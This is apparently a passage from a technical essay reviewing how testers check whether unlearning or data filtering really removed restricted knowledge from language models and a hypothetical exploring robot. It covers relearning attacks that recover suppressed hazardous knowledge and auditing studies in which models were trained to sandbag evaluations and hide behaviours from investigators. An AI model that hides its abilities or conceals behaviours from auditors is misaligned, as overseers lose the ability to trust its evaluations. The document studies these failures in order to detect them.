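If a tester retrains a model on forgotten facts and it then answers questions about them, the tester may simply have taught it the facts again.

Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the forgotten facts at random into two sets, T and V, retrained the model on T and tested it on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing T doesn't help the model guess V. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model can't work that out from the dates of other events, so if it does well on such questions after training on T, it must already have had the information. Training on T can bring back V because unlearning often trains the model not to produce the answers in general, and retraining it on some of them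 reverses this for the rest.

They worked mainly with Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights, and tried three unlearning methods, including RMU. The facts that it had learned in its original training came from a list of twentieth-century events and their years, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each case, they trained on four fifths of the chosen facts and tested on the remaining fifth. They scored each method by its recovery rate:

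R = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

R was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in an RMU model that Li and colleagues had supplied. Probes had found almost none of the knowledge in models edited with the CUT version of RMU, so a tester who relied on probes could have concluded that it was gone.

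The recovery rate somewhat overstates the result because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 52.8%, R is 88%. With four options per question, guessing could account for 25 points of each score. Above that level, the unlearned model has recovered 27.8 of the original model's 35 points, or 79%. A model with no knowledge would have an R of 42%. Sampling error matters less, since each result averages two test sets of 157 questions and has a margin of error of at most 5.5 points.

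To check that T doesn't reveal V, Deeb and Roger also invented a list of people with random birth years. As a never-exposed control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the list. Its best score on the held-out birth years was 31.2%, which shows that T taught it almost nothing about V. Such a control is harder to find for WMDP, because it requires a model whose developers filtered the subject out of its original training data.

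They also used the birthdays for a planted positive control. They taught a model the list by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The knowledge in the first half therefore had to be intact. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought it back to 83%, so in this case, at least, the test recovered most of the knowledge still in the model.

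The birthdays gave a different result without the frozen layers. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model scored about 90%, a recovery rate of 35% would mean a score of 31.5%, practically the same as the never-exposed control. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short period of extra training changes a model only superficially, so unlearning can reverse the change. They warn that studies that first teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make a method look more effective than it is.

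The robot's knowledge might be easier to remove than the language-model results imply, because its one late visit to room 10 might be more like a short period of extra training than like the long original training. One list of birthdays is thin evidence for this, though, and He and Zhang's faults don't test it because they were part of the original training data.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a similar split in *Erase or Hide?*, with facts about celebrities and a smaller Llama model. The model answered 91.92% of the questions correctly before unlearning and none correctly afterwards, with every method they tried. They then retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. The model unlearned with RMU scored 52.63%, which rose to 75.53% when they retrained it on three tenths of the facts.

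They also measured how much individual units in the network raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answers. After unlearning, the units that had raised it still largely did so, and the bigger change was that other units now lowered it. This is what suppression would look like inside the network, but the measure is a gradient-based estimate and doesn't show what removing those units would do.

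### When the retraining text is harmless

Yang and colleagues also retrained their models on ordinary instructions unrelated to celebrities, and many of the forgotten answers returned. Because of this effect, called benign relearning, a developer who only wants to adapt an unlearned model to a new task may accidentally restore its restricted knowledge.

Some of the increases may not be evidence of remaining knowledge. The researchers used 0.33 as the accuracy at which to stop unlearning, which suggests that a random choice is right about a third of the time. If so, a model that scores 0% is avoiding the right answers, and it could rise to 33% by guessing. The RMU model's accuracy rose to 14.29% after training on the instructions, a score it could reach without any knowledge. But guessing can't explain the rise to 63.64% in one Qwen model, which was unlearned by gradient ascent (training that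 increases the model's error on the forget set). The test sets seem to have been small, since several scores are multiples of 1/19.

Researchers disagree about which harmless text brings knowledge back. The BLUR benchmark sorted retraining texts by how close they were to the forgotten subject. For questions about Harry Potter, the closest set described the characters, the next covered wizards and magic in general, and the last was "Lorem ipsum", the Latin filler text used by printers. More knowledge seemed to return when the text was closer to the subject, and the BLUR researchers concluded that topic was the main cause.

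In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison and found two problems with it. The fine-tuning sets differed in size, and each model went through its set once, so models with larger sets got more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking depended on when the researchers stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates and used its best score during training, the sets on closer subjects lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter, the filler led to about as much recovery as the passages on the characters.

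They think that the form of the sentences matters more, and tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They made a model forget ten of the authors, then asked it for their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, where 1 means identical strings.

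The second set recovered more names than the first with all three unlearning methods tested. In one comparison with gradient ascent, the first set recovered no names even after long training, while the second needed only a few updates. The result is more striking because the first set contained the missing names. A question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born includes his name, yet the model still didn't produce it when asked. By Deeb and Roger's standard, the first set would have been an unfair test of the unlearning method, since any recovered names might have been newly taught, but the second set doesn't have this problem.

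This is good evidence that topic isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for syntax. Practice at giving full names may have undone a specific habit of not giving them, and it is hard to separate the form of a question from the kind of answer it requires. The authors were also invented, so the model had learned about them in extra training, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning behaves differently for knowledge learned this way. Yoon and colleagues attribute the filler's success to its similarity to the test questions, which they measure by counting the letters that have to change. This measure rates Latin filler about as similar to an English question as an English passage is, so it is a crude guide to syntax. They also discuss alternatives based on templates and sentence structure. Another explanation is that some suppression may be so weak that almost any further training disturbs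 it.

A tester doesn't have to settle the dispute. Deeb and Roger's retraining questions had the same multiple-choice format as their test questions, even where the subjects differed, so their design would have worked under either explanation. Retraining on only one kind of text is risky, however. Someone who retrained the gradient-ascent model on facts about the forgotten authors, which seems the obvious choice, would have reported that the names were gone.

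### Eleven models and what they regained

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared the effects of retraining across methods in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. TRIAGE measures how much unlearning changed the inside of a model, and where. For a given set of texts, it lists how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, then compares the lists before and after:

shift = ‖F(θ) − F(θ′)‖ / ‖F(θ)‖

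Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after unlearning, and each entry of F is the average squared gradient of the error with respect to one weight. The researchers calculate the shift separately for text on the forgotten subject, text on neighbouring subjects and general text.

Researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, and reported retraining results for 11 of the edited models.

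| Condition after unlearning | Models | Shift on forgotten subject | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | 3 | 0.03–0.08% | 0.21–0.93% | −0.0017 to 0.0056 |
| Changed but working | 5 | 6.06–7.60% | 0.22–2.20% | 0.0586 to 0.3020 |
| Collapsed | 3 | 2.81–14.21% | 11.40–15.26% | 0.0000 to 0.0116 |

The RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the two subjects, which appears to be everything it had lost. Ataee and Triantafillou report that RMU removed 48.4% of the original accuracy. Other methods removed 55.1% and left the model at chance, which is 25%, so the original model must have scored about 56% and RMU must have removed about 27 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 30 points for a variant called Adaptive-RMU, which regained 30.2.

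The measure compares each model only with itself, so unlike a held-out split, it doesn't separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. The three models that had hardly changed offer a partial check. They still answered about as well as the original and had plenty of room to improve, but retraining raised their scores by less than one point, so it evidently taught them little they didn't already know. It could still have retaught the RMU model knowledge that it had lost and the other three had kept.

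Across the 11 models, those with a larger internal shift on the forgotten subject tended to recover more (Spearman rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). This is partly expected, because a model that has hardly changed has little to regain. The correlation is also very uncertain with so few models. A large internal change doesn't mean lasting removal, since the RMU model had one of the larger shifts and recovered completely.

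The collapsed models regained almost nothing, but this doesn't show that their unlearning was durable, because they had become bad at everything. Their perplexity on general text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, was roughly 100 to 1,000 times the original model's. A model in that state can't show what it knows about any subject, and a short period of training may not repair it. A tester who had only the last column of the table might therefore have mistaken the collapse for the most durable unlearning.

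The test therefore can't show whether a collapsed model has kept its knowledge. However, when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of dates. The two studies used different questions, methods and amounts of training, any of which could explain the different outcomes.

The tester can check for collapse by running the recovery test on a permitted subject as well. If unlearning has damaged the model's knowledge of geography, the tester retrains it on some geography questions and sees whether it can answer the others again. If it can't, a failure to recover biology is little evidence that the biology knowledge is gone. Tests of the robot need the same check. A clumsy edit that ruined its steering would make it fail in room 10 and everywhere else, and a few hours of practice in half the room would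 probably not help with the other half.

### When retraining fails and another method works

A model can also work well and resist retraining while still holding the knowledge the tester is looking for. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) describes a case of this in image classifiers. These networks turn an image into a list of features, and a final layer uses the features to pick a class. The researchers made networks forget a whole class, such as one of the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 image set.

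The researchers first tried retraining the network on a few images from the forgotten class, an approach that works on language models. It mostly failed, and where it partly worked, the network became much worse at the other classes. But when they plotted the features, images from the forgotten class still formed their own cluster. Unlearning had only stopped the final layer from assigning images to that class.

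Their prototypical relearning attack uses the grouping directly. It averages the features of a few images from the forgotten class and sets the final layer to assign new images near that average to the class. This restored much of the lost accuracy, in some cases from a single image, and revealed remaining knowledge that ordinary retraining had missed. They limited the loss of accuracy on the other classes to one percentage point.

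This is strong evidence that failed retraining doesn't show a network is safe, but weaker evidence of residual knowledge. The average comes from a technique other researchers designed to recognise new classes from a few examples. A network that had learned about cats and horses might group pictures of dogs quite well without having seen one. To count the restored accuracy as residual knowledge, a tester would have to show that it exceeds the accuracy of a never-exposed network given the same images. Whether the accuracy reflects residual knowledge may not matter to a designer who doesn't want the network to recognise a certain person's face.

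### Data, budget and method

Deeb and Roger define the best unlearning method as the one that leaves the lowest accuracy on V after the most successful recovery attempt. No tester can run every possible attempt. If A(r) is the accuracy on V after attempt r, then

highest A(r) among the attempts tried ≤ highest A(r) among all possible attempts

so the tester's figure is a lower bound. Trying more attempts can raise it but never lower it.

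A negative result holds only for the texts, amount of training and procedure that the tester tried. In the studies above, each of these has changed a verdict. The choice of texts changed the result for the invented authors, and the choice of procedure changed it for the image classes. In BLUR, the amount of training reversed part of the ranking. On the WMDP questions, the set moderately related to the subject overtook the most closely related set after two updates. Deeb and Roger found another case when testing a method meant to make a model resist retraining. When they searched a wider range of settings than usual, accuracy rose as high as it did when they retrained the original model.

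Positive results are limited in the same way. The 88% applies to independent facts that one model had learned in its original training, and Deeb and Roger say their design doesn't cover skills. Someone who learns half of a programming course can work out some of the other half, so a tester can't split a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other. Deeb and Roger also expect the test to fail if a method hides every fact in a different part of the network, because undoing the hiding for T would not undo it for V. As with probes, the tester has to run any wider search on the control too.

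Some newer methods resist the recovery attempts described here. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, and fine-tuning on harmless text then restored much less knowledge. Ha and colleagues scattered the features of the forgotten class so that their average was no longer useful. Yang and colleagues discouraged units from suppressing the answers, and the share of celebrity facts that returned after retraining on a tenth of them fell to 14.81% for Llama and 4.76% for Qwen. But the researchers designed each method to resist a particular kind of recovery and then tested it against that kind. A tester would learn more from an attempt that the designers had not prepared for.

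## Language models trained without the restricted data

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the restricted knowledge, so a tester can never be sure how much is left. Developers can instead remove the restricted text before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biological threats, then fine-tuned the models on that subject for up to 10,000 steps. The filter was imperfect, but their models are close to controls that never saw the material covered by the biology questions in WMDP. Most studies of unlearning have no such controls.

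### Filtering 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and written instructions.

The filter used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the restricted subject. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak version did the same in the first phase, but in the second a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those that looked harmless, so only 4.96% were removed. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed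 for training.

The researchers repeated a little of the permitted text in the filtered models' training data so that these models trained on as many tokens as an unfiltered baseline. They also compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that pushes the internal states for restricted text away from their original directions. Some of the models with circuit breaking had extra training to withstand deliberate disturbances to their internal states.

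The public biology questions are easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a cloze test, in which the model doesn't see the options together. This test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and counts the most probable one as its choice.

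| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

The filtered models scored about chance (25%) on the cloze test. Their multiple-choice scores seem to show residual knowledge, though the options may still give some answers away. The three models that saw only the options scored 50% to 55% on the full set. Without the 405 questions that all three got right, they would still score 27% to 34%. Those models are larger or better trained than the filtered ones and may be better at guessing, but 25% is clearly too low a baseline for this multiple-choice test.

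### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through a collection of papers on the restricted subject, 305 million tokens in total. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, and that filtering improved on the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. They also admit that this isn't much training in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect that an attacker would find it harder to collect good data than to pay for the computation.

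The filtered models were the most resistant in every test but one. In a latent-space attack, the tester adds a disturbance to the model's internal states, tuned to make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, and then tests the model on other questions. This attack was "surprisingly effective" on the filtered models in the multiple-choice test, where the strongest circuit-breaking model resisted it better. It didn't work in the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the disturbance made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general.

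Another of their experiments makes this more plausible. They trained filtered models on deliberately false texts about biological threats, expecting this to make them harder to teach. The models' scores often rose instead, although false texts should not have taught them the right answers. A tester who treated every rise in score as recovered knowledge would have raised a false alarm here, and possibly in the latent-space test too.

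### What the training record adds

A record of filtered training data shows what the model had little opportunity to learn, which a post-training test can't show. It also makes other tests easier to interpret.

For example, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the restricted questions stayed the same. If the articles had taught the answers, the filtered models should have improved too, so the circuit-breaking models had almost certainly kept the knowledge. Without the filtered models, a tester would have had trouble telling recovered knowledge from new learning, as in some of the unlearning studies.

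Fine-tuning a filtered model on the restricted papers also produces a learning curve for a model that lacked the data, which a tester needs to calculate savings. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so other researchers can use them this way. But developers with a different design would need to train their own control. Training a single model took about five days on 128 processors.

### What filtering misses

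The blocklist caught about 98% of restricted documents in a test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were restricted. If 400,000 of the 410 million web documents were restricted (an invented number), about 8,000 would get through. More could get through, because most of the restricted test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and a blocklist built from papers may do worse on forum posts.

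Even a few missed documents can matter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Its error on Spanish fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. A language may be an extreme case, since every story uses the same grammar and common words. A model would probably learn much less about other viruses from a missed paper about one.

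Restricted content also appears in fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computation. Much of the restricted content that a document filter misses is therefore probably in short passages.

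Token filtering can't remove everything either. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's understanding of a subject without containing any material on it, much as one can infer the width of room 10 from the length of the corridor.

Rathi and Radford also found that a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. They think the filtered models are separating familiar material from unfamiliar material, which requires no knowledge of medicine, so this result may not indicate medical knowledge. The same models did worse when a probe had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. A probe for residual knowledge should therefore test for details within the subject.

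Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using restricted material supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, while the circuit-breaking models did not. After fine-tuning, every model could use the summaries to answer. Answers copied from a prompt aren't residual knowledge, but designers who want to limit what a system can do will have to prevent them too.

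### Training against a subject

Filtering does not control how a model behaves on the restricted subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether training a model to do badly on the subject would make it harder to learn later. They also used medicine as the restricted subject, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, once every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took a step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

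To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. RMU is the unlearning method from the previous section, which they applied to the filtered models after training.

| Model size (million weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
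|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. Every model eventually reached the target. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used weaker suppression at the largest size, so the trend with size is uncertain.

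Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Here the filtered models reached the target in about three steps of 40,960 tokens each. The models, subjects and filters differ, but the choice of test probably explains much of the difference. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary. When the filtered model with 521 million weights reached the target, it was no better at medical questions than before. Its excess error on the correct answers, relative to the unfiltered model, had risen from 1.37 to 1.54.

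A result from Shilov and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained models on Wikipedia without its biology articles and then fine-tuned them on biology. The models had already learned Wikipedia's style, and they needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model. A tester who measures savings should therefore choose a target that a model can't reach by learning style alone.

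### When slow learning doesn't mean ignorance

Savings depend on how hard a system is to train as well as on what it already knows, and DETER was designed to make training harder. If a tester used the largest filtered model as the control for the DETER model, the savings would be 1 − 20.36, or about −19. Read only as a measure of knowledge, that figure would mean the DETER model knows far less about medicine than a model that had hardly encountered it.

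Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's error on PubMed text was 0.21 higher than that of the unfiltered model of the same size, and the DETER model's was 8.04 higher. Missing data can't explain most of the DETER model's increase, because the filtered model lacked the same documents in ordinary training. The DETER model had learned to predict medical text badly, and fine-tuning had to reverse this before the model could catch up.

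Slow learning could therefore hide residual knowledge. Suppose what a model already knows would halve its training time, but suppression makes training take 20 times as long. The savings would be 1 − 0.5 × 20, or −9, so the tester would see no head start. Timing the model on a neutral subject would reveal a general difficulty with learning, but not one limited to medicine.

A better control would receive the same suppression. Both models would train against the medical documents, but only the tested one would also have learned from them in the ordinary way. Glarou and Jaggi made a similar comparison at their smallest size. Suppression slowed fine-tuning even when they left the medical documents in ordinary training, and removing those documents as well slowed it further for the same loss of general performance. The model that had learned from the documents may have kept some of that knowledge,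 or the two kinds of training may have interfered with each other. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a larger model might have room to retain medical knowledge despite suppression. They leave open whether slow relearning means that the model has less residual knowledge or that its knowledge is organised differently.

A DETER model has also trained on restricted documents, even though that training pushed its predictions away from them. Its weights depend on the documents' contents, so its training record can't support a claim that it was never exposed to them.

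However, exposure doesn't always make relearning measurably faster. Shilov and colleagues tested a method that lets a model learn from biology articles but directs what it learns into a reserved part of the network, which they then erase. The model needed 92 million tokens to catch up, as many as their strictest filtered model, while one treated with RMU needed 13 million. The erasure may have worked, but we can't tell from relearning time alone whether the model had never learned the biology, had lost it or had become harder to teach.

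### Filtering a curious agent's experience

These studies used fixed collections of text, so their results may not hold for an agent that gathers its own data. A robot's designers could try to establish provenance (a record of where its knowledge came from) by logging all its experience, labelling the restricted observations and removing them before training the world model. Each of these steps is harder for a robot's experience than for text.

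The log has to include every frame that reached the replay buffer and every dataset used to train the robot's pretrained parts. Those parts may come from a company that doesn't disclose its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues could filter their whole collection before training began, and the filtering took about a day and a half. But a robot's world model trains while the robot is still exploring, so the filter has to check each frame before it enters the buffer.

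Designers also have to decide what to do with a restricted frame. Rathi and Radford compared loss masking and removal for text. With loss masking, the model reads the restricted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal replaces them with a blank marker. At the largest model size, removal took more than four times as much fine-tuning to undo as loss masking. For a robot, loss masking corresponds to multiplying the world model's loss by the mask m, and removal corresponds to blanking the frame. Blanking is probably safer, especially for a world model with a memory like Dreamer's.

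Labelling is likely to be the weakest step. Suppose the robot records a million frames, 2,000 of which show part of room 10, and a detector performs as well as the blocklist did. It would miss 40 restricted frames and discard about 2,500 harmless ones. The loss of harmless frames is small, but the 40 missed frames could all show the same thing, such as a reflection of the table in a window across the corridor, and might be enough to learn where the table stands.

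Curiosity makes this worse because a curious agent, unlike a collection of web pages, may seek out the filter's mistakes. If the mask uses the same detector as the filter, the robot receives the full bonus for any restricted view that the detector misses, and the filter lets those frames into the buffer. The robot then has a reason to return to the reflection until its world model can predict it.

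Dropping the mask and relying on the filter wouldn't solve this. The world model would never train on the frames that the filter caught, so its error on them would stay high. The bonus for looking at room 10 would never fade, so the robot would spend more time there and give the detector more chances to fail.

A complete log would at least help designers correct mistakes. If they discovered the reflection a month later, they could find it in the log and train a new world model without those frames. The new model could also serve as a control for the original, although some of its permitted data might exist only because the reflection had attracted the robot. To allow such corrections, the log would have to keep the frames that the filter removed, so the designers would have to store restricted content and keep it out of later training.

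## How much several negative results together should reassure

Even with a complete log of the robot's training data, its designers will probably want to test it. Suppose they run all four kinds of test, and none finds any sign that the robot knows room 10. Four negative results are more reassuring than one, but how much more depends on how often each test misses knowledge the robot has, and on whether the tests tend to miss it in the same cases.

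### One negative result

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after new evidence. For a negative test result, it gives

P(K | negative) = P(K) · (1 − d) / [P(K) · (1 − d) + (1 − P(K)) · (1 − f)]

Here K is the hypothesis that the robot has residual knowledge of the room, and P(K) is the prior, the probability the designers assigned to K before the test. The detection rate d is the chance of a positive result when the knowledge is present, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance of one when it is absent. For a given f, a higher d makes a negative result stronger evidence against K. If d equals f, the formula returns the prior, however thorough the test seemed.

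Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability that a robot has absorbed knowledge of the room is 30%, and that a probe detects this knowledge 60% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of 1,000 robots like this one, 300 would have the knowledge. The probe would miss 120 of them and correctly return a negative result for 630 of the other 700. Of the 750 negative results, 120, or 16%, would come from robots that have the knowledge.

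### Four negative results

In this example, the other three tests also have a false-alarm rate of 10%. Fine-tuning recovery detects absorbed knowledge 50% of the time, behavioural elicitation 70% and savings 60%. If the misses are independent, a robot that knows the room passes all four tests with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%. A robot that doesn't know it passes all four with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. After four negative results, the probability that the robot knows the room is about 1.5%.

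Now suppose that in 20% of the cases where the knowledge is present, a shared cause makes all four tests come back negative. In the other 80%, the tests work as before. The chance that all four tests miss the knowledge rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.024, or about 22%, and the final probability rises to about 12.5%.

| Negative results so far | Independent misses | Shared cause in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
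| None | 30% | 30% |
| Probing | 16.0% | 19.8% |
| Probing and fine-tuning | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| Probing, fine-tuning and elicitation | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| All four | 1.5% | 12.5% |

With the shared cause, the fourth test hardly changes the probability that restricted knowledge remains. Four negative results leave that probability at 12.5%, so they reassure the designers about as much as a single negative from elicitation would if nothing ever defeated it and it had a 70% detection rate.

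The shared cause also lowers each test's overall detection rate, from 60% to 48% for the probe. But if the tests had these lower rates and still missed independently, four negatives would leave only 4.5%, so most of the increase comes from the tests missing together.

The 12.5% assumes that a defeated test never raises a false alarm. If defeated tests kept their 10% false-alarm rate, the figure would be 8.9%. Under either assumption, adding more tests with the same weakness could never bring the figure below about 7.9%. The designers would do better to make the shared cause less common. If it affected 5% of cases instead of 20%, four negatives would leave 4.5%. A good record of the training data would also help by lowering the prior. With a prior of 5%, four negatives would leave 1.7% even if the shared cause still affected 20% of cases.

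About 34% of robots that know nothing about the room would test positive on at least one of the four tests, which can tempt a tester to rerun only the positive test and report the rerun if it is negative. These figures don't apply to results obtained that way, because the same procedure would also clear many robots that do know the room.

### What could defeat every test at once

All four tests, not just probing, are based on the designers' description of the restricted content. If the description leaves out something important, the robot can pass every test and still know it. Using more kinds of test doesn't help. The designers could ask two groups to describe the restricted content independently, then test for everything in either description.

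Damage to the system is another plausible cause of negative results, since a badly edited robot may show no knowledge of anything, including room 10. The tester can check for this before running the tests. Ataee and Triantafillou, who measured how unlearning changed language models internally, class an edit as globally destructive when the change for general text exceeds 1% and is at least 75% as large as the change for the forgotten subject or its neighbours, whichever is larger. They chose the 75% threshold to fit their own results, so it may not suit a world model.

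The auditors may also lack access or time. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested this with language models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their ability on evaluations. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and probe the models' internal states, but they couldn't retrain the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two models that were hiding ability and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain, they found the model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The robot's testers could have the same difficulty if its manufacturer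 let them give it goals but not open or retrain the network. If they then ran four behavioural tests, all four would be likely to miss the same things.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that one cause can weaken many tests. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and also trained the models not to admit to it. An automated investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour, and could chat with the model and use one extra tool. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against admitting it. On these models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chatting alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some of the tools read internal states and others only prompted the model,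 so using different kinds of tools didn't by itself prevent the shared weakness. However, these models hid behaviours, and tests for facts about a room may be less likely to miss together.

Models can also resist a test because someone trained them to. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning.

### Measuring how often the tests miss

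Testers can use planted positive controls, such as He and Zhang's contaminated world models, to replace invented detection rates with measured ones. A colleague could train some robots in a building where room 10 contains distinctive furniture, then mix them with never-exposed robots without telling the testers which are which. The share of planted robots that a test misses is an estimate of 1 − d, and the share of never-exposed robots that it flags is an estimate of f.

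These estimates need more robots than one might expect. If a test detects the content in all 20 of 20 planted robots, its miss rate could still be about 14%, because a test with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect record. In general, after n detections in n trials, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The testers would need 59 detections in a row to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. Each trial has to use a separately trained robot, because testing one robot 20 times shows only how reliably the test works on that robot.

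Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate detection rates from one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice round. In the first phase of the main game, the investigators caught one of the two models that were hiding ability, so the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

The testers can also measure how often all four tests miss together by running all of them on every planted robot. If at least one test detects the content in each of 20 planted robots, the joint miss rate could still be 14%. With a prior of 30%, four negatives on the real robot would then leave about an 8.3% chance that it has the content. To establish a joint miss rate of no more than 2.4%, the figure for tests that miss independently, the testers would need 124 planted robots without a joint miss.

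Even planted controls would not cover every shared cause. The testers know what kind of content they planted, so these controls can't reveal whether the designers described the real restricted content wrongly. They can reveal the effects of damage only if the planted robots go through the same edits as the tested one. They can also show how a limited budget affects the results, as long as the testers spend no more time on each planted robot than on the tested one.

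The detection rate also depends on how much content the testers plant. They could look for something like chemistry's detection limit, the smallest quantity of a substance that a method can reliably find. Suppose they train four groups of 20 robots that visit room 10 once, five times, 20 times or 80 times, and a probe detects the knowledge in 4, 11, 19 and 20 of them, respectively. If the real robot went in five times, according to its log, the relevant detection rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 77%. Testers who had trained only the 80-visit group would have reported a rate of 100%.

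### Whether planted content resembles explored content

Measured detection rates apply to the real robot only if the planted content is about as hard to find as content the robot absorbs while exploring. There is good reason to doubt this for language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's internal states before and after this training, using only the first five tokens of unrelated web text.

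The differences still revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added them to a model's internal states, the model produced text similar to its training data, even in answer to unrelated prompts. An automated investigator with access to the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as one that could only prompt the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying details. Detection rates measured on models like these would probably overestimate how well the same method finds knowledge that a model picked up among millions of other documents.

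Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, but the models sometimes learned the intended content less well. Minder and colleagues can't rule out other remaining differences.

The planting method also made a large difference in *AuditBench*. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession, and 22.2% of the time with the hardest models. If these were detection rates for the robot, and the false-alarm rate were 10%, a negative result would lower a prior of 30% to 19% in the first case but only to 27% in the second. Sheshadri and colleagues say that researchers don't know which kind of planted model best represents future systems, and that content learned more diffusely may be harder to find than anything planted in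 the study.

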